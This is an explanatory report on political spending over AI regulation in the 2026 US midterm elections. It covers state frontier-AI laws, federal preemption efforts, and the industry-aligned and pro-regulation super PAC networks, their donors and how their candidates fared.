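# AI regulation and campaign money in the November 2026 US midterm elections

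## State AI laws, federal override and super PACs before the election

Groups seeking to influence the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) spent more than $110 million on the November 3, 2026 elections to the US Congress, by Bloomberg's count. One set of groups, funded mostly by technology investors and executives, wanted light rules and a single national standard in place of state laws. Another set, funded partly by the AI company Anthropic, backed candidates who favored stricter rules. Several candidates had written state AI laws. Democrats took both the House of Representatives and the Senate from President Donald Trump's Republicans, and most of the industry-aligned money in close races went to losing candidates.

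The spending grew out of a dispute over who should write the rules for AI. Congress had passed no general AI law by election day, while states had been passing their own for years.

### State laws and federal preemption

Since 2016, California has enacted more AI rules than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Many early state bills were broad, and some would have held developers accountable for bias in their systems. Governors who thought these bills too burdensome for the industry vetoed or otherwise blocked them. Legislators came back with narrower bills on how chatbots deal with children or how employers use AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June.

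The state laws at the center of the campaign concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require developers of frontier models to write protocols for preventing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. By June 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed a similar bill almost unanimously. The Illinois bill also requires developers to hire an independent auditor to review whether they follow their own policies. Colorado instead passed a law against discrimination by algorithms, which it later repealed.

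Congress can override these state laws through federal preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress may also bar states from regulating an entire subject. Congress could set a national standard and let states go beyond it, which would preempt very little. It could also set a standard that no state may exceed, or bar state rules without setting any standard.

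*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the industry argues for preemption on the grounds that 50 different regimes would slow development and give China an advantage. Opponents, including members of both parties, civil liberties groups and consumer groups, feared that preemption would benefit very large companies that already face little oversight. Some lawmakers take a position in between, such as Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who objects to preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

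### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws was a clause in a large budget bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and it set no federal safety standard. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal broadband money. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left preemption out of the final text.

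Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list the state rules it found objectionable, and threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with such laws. The White House said it would leave alone state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

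The order did not ban state AI laws, although many headlines said it did. The blogger Mike Masnick made this objection the next day in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025). An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a given state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. The privacy group EPIC has fought each federal move with the same argument and was still doing so after the election, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

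For half a year the order had little visible effect. As of mid-June 2026, the Associated Press found no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money, as it had threatened. State legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The administration pressed harder that summer. In July it released a proposal against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In August the Justice Department filed in support of Elon Musk's company xAI in its federal court challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools. The judge was still weighing an injunction, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

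The White House had meanwhile published a "national policy framework" that asked Congress to do what the order could not. The most developed response was a joint draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Prominent members of both parties attacked it within days.

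Even so, the Obernolte-Trahan bill differed from the 2025 clause, which would have blocked state AI laws for a decade without imposing any requirements on developers. The bill would shorten the block to three years and, in exchange, require large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk".

### Why AI became a campaign subject

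Part of that shift came from the spring 2026 releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could both help carry out complex cyberattacks. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, described the political effects in its May newsletter, *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. On April 29 Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for international coordination on safety. After a summit in Beijing in mid-May, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed working together on "guardrails". The White House was by then considering an executive order on oversight of frontier models, and the Commerce Department had signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking the government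 to vet every model before release.

By September AI companies were themselves issuing warnings about national security, and some people in the industry were talking about human extinction. House Speaker Mike Johnson called those fears overstated. He said on September 15 that companies that wanted to slow down should do so and did not need the government to tell them. Trump had gone further on social media, using the words "hoax" and "sick conspiracy". Republicans were not united behind them. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted regulation to begin with the industry. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington that also featured Sanders and Trahan.

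None of this produced a law before the vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) counted several bipartisan safety bills in mid-September, including one for a federal testing program and one for a "kill switch" in powerful models, but found that none had enough support to advance. Two weeks later, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, conceded that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The only measure that still had a plausible chance dealt with AI's electricity costs, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney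 General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

The administration chose voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That same day, Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The executives promised company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight. The accord created no regulator, and Franzen (2026) noted in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated language that ended up in it. When voters went to the polls, the state laws were still in force, there was no federal standard, and preemption was still the industry's main request.

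### Super PACs, their arms and allied nonprofits

The industry had begun pursuing that request through elections more than a year earlier. Leading the Future, the largest of the industry-aligned groups, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. Its backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It set out to win a national framework that preempts state rules and to defeat lawmakers who push tougher ones.

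State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, announced campaigns for the House in the same week of October 2025. Both were running for safe seats, so the real contest would be the June primary rather than the November election. *The AI midterms have already begun*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, predicted that the new super PACs would target both men as a warning to others, and that wealthy supporters of AI safety would support the two candidates.

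In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and corporations could not donate to federal candidates at all.

A super PAC (political action committee) is exempt from these limits because it gives candidates no money. Two court decisions in 2010 made this possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend on elections independently of candidates, and in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. A super PAC can therefore accept any sum from a person, company or union and spend all of it telling people how to vote, but it may not coordinate its advertising with a campaign.

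A super PAC must also report every donor of more than $200 to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. It must report its independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without being coordinated with a campaign, much faster. These reports are due within 48 hours once the spending reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours at $1,000 in the last weeks of a race. Donations that arrive in those same weeks appear only in a report due 30 days after the election, so voters can see which super PAC is buying the final advertisements but not who gave it money in those weeks.

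The large AI networks also run separate arms to support Democratic and Republican candidates. Each arm is legally a super PAC, with the same freedoms and reporting duties as any other. A political ad must identify the committee behind it, but federal law does not require a super PAC to list its main donors in the ad. A network can therefore address Democratic voters under one name and Republican voters under another while drawing on the same few donors. The parent committee may give an arm unlimited sums, and because both report the transfer, adding their totals together counts that money twice.

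Most of the allied nonprofits are "social welfare" organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. They may lobby and advertise about issues without limit, and they may also support or oppose candidates as long as this is not their primary activity. They generally do not have to name their donors publicly. The main exception is for people who give specifically to pay for election advertising, but few donors state that purpose in writing. If a nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the original donors usually remain undisclosed. Watchdogs call this kind of funding "dark money".

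An issue advertisement can praise or attack a politician by name without asking for a vote, and much of that spending never appears in FEC records. Donors can also restrict how their money is used. Anthropic gave its money for the pro-regulation side to a nonprofit and restricted it to policy education, according to Stan.

### The result

On the morning of November 4, Franzen cited a partial count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats that Democrats had taken from Republicans. The final Senate count was nine seats, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. Altimari and Lesniewski (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* that Alaska, the last of the nine, brought the Democratic caucus to 56 of the 100 seats on November 17.

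Several of those states had voted Republican for decades, and Democrats won House seats in similar areas. With Democrats doing that well, a group that backed Republicans in competitive races was likely to lose most of them, whatever its position on AI.

Democrats won their 260th House seat on December 3, when a recount in southern Minnesota put them ahead by 317 votes. Republicans have 173 seats, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026). No party has held a larger House majority since the 1990 elections, when Democrats won 267 seats, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). The last two seats, Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts, are undecided because no candidate won a majority in November. Both districts hold runoffs on December 12, according to *Democrats may still win 3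 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026).

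## Leading the Future and its loss in the South Carolina Senate race

### Launch, donors and aims

Leading the Future announced itself in August 2025 with about $100 million. In its press release, it said it represented "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" and would support candidates with a pro-AI agenda (Piper, 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*). It took its plan to defeat supporters of stricter regulation from the cryptocurrency industry (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*). Its head, Josh Vlasto, is also a longtime adviser and spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, according to Molly White, a writer who tracks both industries' election money.

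The largest known gifts to Leading the Future, of $25 million each, came from Marc Andreessen, from Ben Horowitz, and from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, according to FEC filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor, was another early backer. He is a major donor to Democrats, which helped because the network wanted allies in both parties. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, helped found the network, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

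The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. By June 22, 2026, its committees had put $23.5 million into dozens of contests in states including Texas, Illinois and Montana. That figure comes from the research group OpenSecrets, in an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Leading the Future also gave money to a PAC backing Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, where politicians were fighting over state AI rules.

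Leading the Future's list of opponents grew during the year. Besides candidates who wanted stricter AI laws, the network campaigned against those who wanted to slow data center construction, especially through moratoriums, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). It later added a super PAC, Building the Future, for this purpose.

### The donors pull back

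Brockman was the first big donor to stop giving. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would contribute $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money did not arrive in the first or second quarter.

Brockman had described the first gift as personal, but OpenAI employees criticized it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions. On June 1, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on the subject for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which drew on internal Slack messages. In the published post, OpenAI wrote that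 no outside political group spoke for the company. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the network reflected on OpenAI and distracted people there. He added that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time".

Brockman never announced the decision publicly. It became known on September 30, when the Times reported on his message. In July, a group of OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future's candidates. The Guardrails Alliance later said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. As a rival, the group has an interest in saying so, but the message supports its claim, since Brockman apologized for the distraction and ruled out further gifts in consecutive sentences.

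Conway's change of heart became public in October, when Politico quoted Jay Carney as saying that Conway regretted ever giving money to the operation. The account is secondhand, but Carney, who was press secretary in Barack Obama's White House, now heads policy and communications at Conway's firm, SV Angel, according to Clarke (2026) in *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*.

That same week Leading the Future filed its report for July through September, which listed no new donations. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

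### Late money in safe seats

The biggest spending might still lie ahead, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), which drew on the latest FEC filings.

Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, less than $5 million above the OpenSecrets figure from June. The network had spent about $4.65 million of that total in the preceding month. If the two counts are comparable, it spent almost nothing on candidates between late June and mid-September. More than a quarter of the $28.4 million went to opposing Alex Bores in a single New York primary.

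When the spending resumed, most of it went to candidates who were going to win anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The total includes spending on primaries and covers both the industry-aligned and the pro-regulation networks.

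Leading the Future's share of spending in competitive races was higher if only the general election is counted. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 percent of it (about $2.3 million) in competitive races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. The network's only competitive race was in South Carolina, where it supported Senator Darline Graham. It finished with about $10 million in general election spending, still mostly in safe seats, according to Stan.

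Spending on a sure winner cannot change who holds the seat, but it may win goodwill from someone who will vote on AI bills. Some of the choices are hard to explain even as attempts to win goodwill. The network spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin took this as a sign that the network had strayed from its original mission. It may also have hoped to stay on good terms with a member who was certain to be re-elected.

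Critics gave several reasons for the network's retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout and dislikes AI systems that nobody asked for. Hashim argued that the network had tied itself to preemption without a federal standard, which voters' demand for regulation had made untenable. He also argued that it had courted donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves, as Fairshake had done earlier, and that its founders had not foreseen how much money employees of AI companies would raise against them.

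Claypool and Hashim were both inferring Leading the Future's motives from outside, and the group did not answer Sledge's request for comment. The network still had tens of millions of dollars when it chose to spend so little, so a shortage of cash does not explain the retreat.

### What the network raised, spent and kept

In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its largest reported gifts, from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, add up to $75 million. Leading the Future itself took in $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

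Some of the difference may be in allied nonprofits such as Build American AI, which is backed by Andreessen and Brockman. In September, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reported that the group said it had $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, starting in three battleground states. The network may also have counted pledges it had not yet received. When it announced the $140 million, the Brockmans' second $25 million was already late, and Brockman had not yet told his staff that he would give no more. The $100 million figure at the launch could have a similar origin, because the $50 million that the Brockmans pledged and the $50 million that Andreessen and Horowitz eventually gave add up to that amount.

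Most of the network's spending in 2026 went through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported spending $17.4 million since December through Summit Ridge Media Group. Think Big spent $21.3 million through Lantern Production Consultants. The payments covered services including ad production, media placement and consulting, according to Bot Mutiny.

Together the two companies received $38.7 million, about $10 million more than the network had spent according to Hashim and Irwin's mid-October count. Their count probably covers only independent expenditures, while a committee's payments to a contractor can also include general consulting, polling and work for later use.

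The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint about these companies in May. Super PACs have to report whom they pay as well as who funds them. The complaint alleges that American Mission and Think Big broke this rule by naming the Delaware companies instead of the consultants, pollsters and advertisers who did the work. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, told The Intercept that the vendors may not have wanted the public to see their names in FEC reports.

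Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. Political committees often report a payment to a media firm without listing every subcontractor the firm hires, so the legality of the group's tactics depends largely on whether the Delaware companies do real work or merely pass the money on. The FEC has not settled the question. It needs four commissioners to act on a complaint, and in late October it had fewer than four.

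The watchdog also objects to the other side. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published on September 29, 2026, counts Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies whose money and executives are buying political influence. It calls for disclosure rules that would make such money easier to trace, and for stricter enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates.

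Reports of how much Leading the Future had left differ by more than $10 million:

| Date of report | Money left | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | $31 million | Leading the Future, from the latest filings | Axios |
| October 16 | Over $20 million | Leading the Future and its affiliated PACs, from their latest disclosures | Hashim and Irwin |
| October 29 | $34 million | The whole network, from its most recent report | Bot Mutiny, summarizing Sledge |
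| November 5 | Just over $20 million | The network at the end of the election cycle | Stan |

Campaign spending cannot explain the drop from $34 million to just over $20 million. The network's general election total rose by less than $3 million between October 26 and the vote, and the lower figure had already appeared in mid-October. The reports may count different committees or draw on different filings, since super PACs that report quarterly had one deadline on October 15 and another, for the first two weeks of the month, on October 22.

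Subtracting the $38.7 million paid to the Delaware companies from the three $25 million gifts leaves about $36 million, which fits the higher number better. But this rough check does not rule out the lower number, because the network had other donors, other costs and other groups to fund, such as the PAC for Donalds. On either figure, Leading the Future ended the campaign with at least twice as much money as it had spent on the general election.

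### South Carolina

Graham, the Republican incumbent, was running for a full Senate term against Annie Andrews, a Democrat and a doctor. The race became unexpectedly tight, and the data center industry made it the first target of its election spending, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026).

Two committees in the Leading the Future network paid for the effort. American Mission is the network's Republican arm, and Building the Future is its new super PAC for supporters of data centers. Building the Future had spent $400,000 on Graham by October 16, although it had reported no donations through September 30. Hashim and Irwin concluded that it must have raised money since then. Donors who gave after October 14 could stay unnamed until the post-election report on December 3.

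Andrews had begun to use the money against Graham before then. She called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and by late September a website with that name was asking for donations and sending readers to Andrews's campaign page. *Data Center Darline* quoted Graham as saying "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." It accused her of supporting nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for the industry and warned of higher electricity and water bills.

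The site also said that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million on Graham, and named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as the people behind it. Such spending becomes public within days, so an opponent can use the figures during the campaign. AI was also a local issue in South Carolina, where Spartanburg residents had gone to court over a data center project worth nearly $3 billion, arguing that officials had denied them a meaningful public review.

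Leading the Future kept spending on Graham until the end. Andrews won by 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent. Sataua called the race the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election.

Published totals for that spending differ. Sataua reported that American Mission and Building the Future spent $4,801,981 in support of Graham. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) put the AI money supporting Graham at nearly $4.1 million. The gap is odd because Sataua took her number from White's own tracker, Tech Influence Watch, and both articles appeared the morning after the election.

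The most likely cause of the difference between White's and Sataua's totals is timing. The tracker's total can rise quickly as late spending reports come in, and White may have taken her figure from it earlier than Sataua did, though neither article confirms this. One total may also include payments that the other leaves out. The primary does not explain the difference, because White's total includes Graham's primary runoff as well as the general election, and Sataua's covers the whole election cycle.

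The spending did not save Graham, but it is harder to know whether it lost her votes. Andrews evidently thought the issue helped her, since she built a website around it. Yet Democrats also took Republican seats where the AI industry had spent little. In Kansas, AI groups spent only $81,000 on the Republican senator, Roger Marshall, by White's count, and he lost too. In such a year, Graham might well have lost even without the spending.

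### The network's record in other races

Leading the Future's record looks much better with the primaries included. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their nominations, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. It also opposed Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher, although Lasher campaigned on AI safety too.

White has argued that the industry's super PACs put fairly small sums behind near-certain winners, partly to buy or reward loyalty and partly to raise their own win rates. She therefore expected the industry's account of the midterms to be very different from hers.

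The network won at least one of the closer contests in November. In Florida's 25th district, Think Big spent $259,574 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, according to Sataua, while CNBC put the sum at $310,000. Moskowitz beat the Republican Scott Singer by 51.5 percent to 46.4 percent. The result was a defeat for the pro-regulation network Public First, whose Republican arm had spent $857,426 on Singer.

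In Montana's 1st district, American Mission spent $590,428 on the Republican Aaron Flint, who conceded to the Democrat Sam Forstag. In North Carolina's 1st, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to support Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. She won the nomination, which counts as a success in the network's primary record. The Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, by about three points.

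## Public First and the other groups that backed stricter AI rules

### Founders and structure

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First in November 2025. It was a response to Leading the Future, an industry-aligned network that had launched three months earlier. In a press release quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, Stewart and Carson promised to back candidates who would resist "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that gathered more than 25,000 petitions asking the House Democrats' AI commission to oppose preemption.

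The network consists of Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and three super PACs. Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the super PAC for Republicans, and Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, the one for Democrats, according to *Public First*, a profile in Molly White's Citation Needed spending tracker. The third super PAC, also named Public First, works with both parties.

Most of the money in the spring of 2026 went to the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily to support Alex Bores in New York. Axios reported from the filings that the Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million from April through June and gave $3.3 million of it to Jobs and Democracy. Public First Action, a nonprofit whose donors are mostly unknown, gave nearly $10 million in the same period, about three quarters of what Jobs and Democracy received from its two sister organizations.

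Bores lost, and the three super PACs ended June with about $2.1 million between them, while Leading the Future had $31 million. But the nonprofit Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million to date, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation.

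### What the network asks of candidates

In February, Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, Senate, governor and attorney general. It asks for their positions on transparency, child protection, AI's effects on jobs, national security risks, whistleblower protections, and how federal and state governments should divide the work of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

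Public First Action opposes preempting state AI laws unless Congress replaces them with stronger safeguards. It also wants export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at the most immediate serious dangers, which it sees as biological weapons and cyberattacks made with AI.

Public First's network could accept a federal law that preempts state AI rules. Carson told CNBC that if Congress produced a comprehensive federal approach, "then preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." Leading the Future accepts some guardrails, including protections for children. The two networks disagree mainly about how strict a federal law must be before it may replace state laws.

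The first advertisements show that Republicans could get the groups' support without sharing their whole program. In Tennessee, Public First Action praised two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second would write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws. In Nebraska, Defending Our Values supported Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to limit foreign adversaries' access to AI chips.

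### Anthropic's gifts and their condition

For two months, most news reports misstated the purpose of Anthropic's first gift. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 12 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which it said would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The announcement did not mention any limit on election spending. Bloomberg published *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) the same day, and many other outlets also assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertising.

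Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* first reported in April that Anthropic had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. A company spokesperson disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions.

On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. This time it published the condition and worded it more broadly. Public First Action may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The company said it made the new gift because of how fast AI was advancing. Its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

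Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money in May to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates. Five other Anthropic employees together gave the super PAC more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The super PAC sent nearly everything it raised that quarter to Jobs and Democracy, so much of the employees' money probably helped pay for the Bores campaign.

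The condition does not completely separate Anthropic's corporate money from elections. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Gottheimer was up for re-election, but Transformer pointed out that such an issue ad does not necessarily count as political activity.

The gifts also let the nonprofit put more of other donors' money into campaigns. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep political activity below half of its spending, so each dollar Public First Action spends on policy education allows it to spend almost a dollar from someone else on elections. If it spends all $40 million from Anthropic as the company requires, it could add nearly $40 million in election spending, provided other donors supply the money.

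Transformer warned in April that without Anthropic's money for campaigns, the network might turn out to be a "paper tiger". It also argued that the confusion had helped Public First, because politicians and donors believed a very rich company was behind it. By the end of June the network had found enough money elsewhere to outspend Leading the Future in New York, by about $15 million to $8 million.

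### Is Anthropic paying for rules that suit it?

Citation Needed describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic and reports that critics suspect the company of promoting policies that would benefit its business. The network's own figures seem to contradict the claim about funding. Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million raised by the end of June, and its share was at most 40 percent even after the July gift. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given. Most of these gifts cannot be checked because they went to the nonprofit.

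The suspicion about motives has a plausible basis. A rich company can pay for testing, outside evaluation and security more easily than a newcomer can. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on chips and measures against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on the output of a better one. Both would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Anthropic answered in February that effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It said that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, so that smaller companies would not bear the cost. In July it also asked for civil penalties, independent evaluation and a government power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

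The exemption addresses the complaint about small developers, though it would not help a company trying to catch up with the leaders. The power to block a release is better evidence against the critics, since Anthropic makes some of the models most likely to trigger it. Anthropic's positions on export controls and distillation are weak evidence of its motives, because they fit both its commercial interest and its stated concern for national security.

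### Which candidates won

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them won, according to Bloomberg's count in November. Carson had told CNBC in July that the network planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, though he may have been including state contests.

The table lists some of the network's main contests, with spending and results from Sataua, White and Citation Needed.

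| Candidate | Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York's 12th | About $15 million | Lost the primary |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina's 4th | $1.6 million | Won the primary |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado's 8th | $600,000 against his opponent | Won, unseating a Republican |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | $274,485 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida's 25th | $857,426 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
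| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama's 2nd | $960,000 in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |

In *Election results*, White treats a race as competitive if independent raters call it a toss-up or say it only leans toward one party. Her competitive races include those in Alabama, Colorado and Nebraska. Sataua also placed Florida's 25th among the closest contests. Public First was on the winning side in two of these four races, once with a Democrat and once with a Republican.

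Marques is the clearest example of a candidate who won a primary with Public First's support and then lost the general election. A new map had made Alabama's 2nd district more favorable to Republicans, giving their nominee a good chance of winning the seat. Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win the nomination. Crypto groups then spent more than $200,000 supporting him and opposing the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, whom the crypto industry had helped elect two years earlier.

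In Florida, the network had also spent $740,300 against another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Including the money for Singer, it spent about $1.6 million on the race for a seat that stayed Democratic.

Ricketts won, but Public First deserves little of the credit. Fairshake, the crypto network, spent $13.5 million in the general election against his independent opponent, Dan Osborn. That is about 50 times what Public First spent on Ricketts, and White found that Public First's money went to the primary.

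Apart from its support for Bores in New York, the network spent more to support Republicans than Democrats, according to an earlier tally by Citation Needed. The tally covered $23.3 million in spending, of which 67 percent supported Democrats and 28 percent supported Republicans. Excluding the $13.2 million for Bores leaves about $2.4 million for Democrats and $6.5 million for Republicans. The largest sums for Republicans were $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz in Texas's 35th district and just under $1 million for Celeste Maloy in Utah's 3rd.

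Public First worked with both parties, which makes sense for a group that wants a law to outlast one Congress. But this meant it backed many Republicans in a year when the party lost heavily. The balance shifted somewhat toward Democrats in October, when the network gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener in San Francisco.

### Guardrails Alliance

Two Democratic operatives founded the Guardrails Alliance in June 2026. Its supporters include union members, AI safety researchers and progressives, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Its donors include current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future. The Guardrails Alliance campaigns for AI safety and workers' rights, and against what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to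 buy elections.

The super PAC had less than $400,000 at the end of June. By mid-October, it and an affiliated nonprofit had raised $11.7 million, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). In the same week, Hashim and Irwin put spending on attacks against the other network's candidates at only $1.2 million.

The clearest example of the group's method is North Carolina's 1st district, where it spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout after Leading the Future had helped her win the Republican primary. Leading the Future helped her only in the primary, so in November she was still associated with its network but had no comparable effort to defend her.

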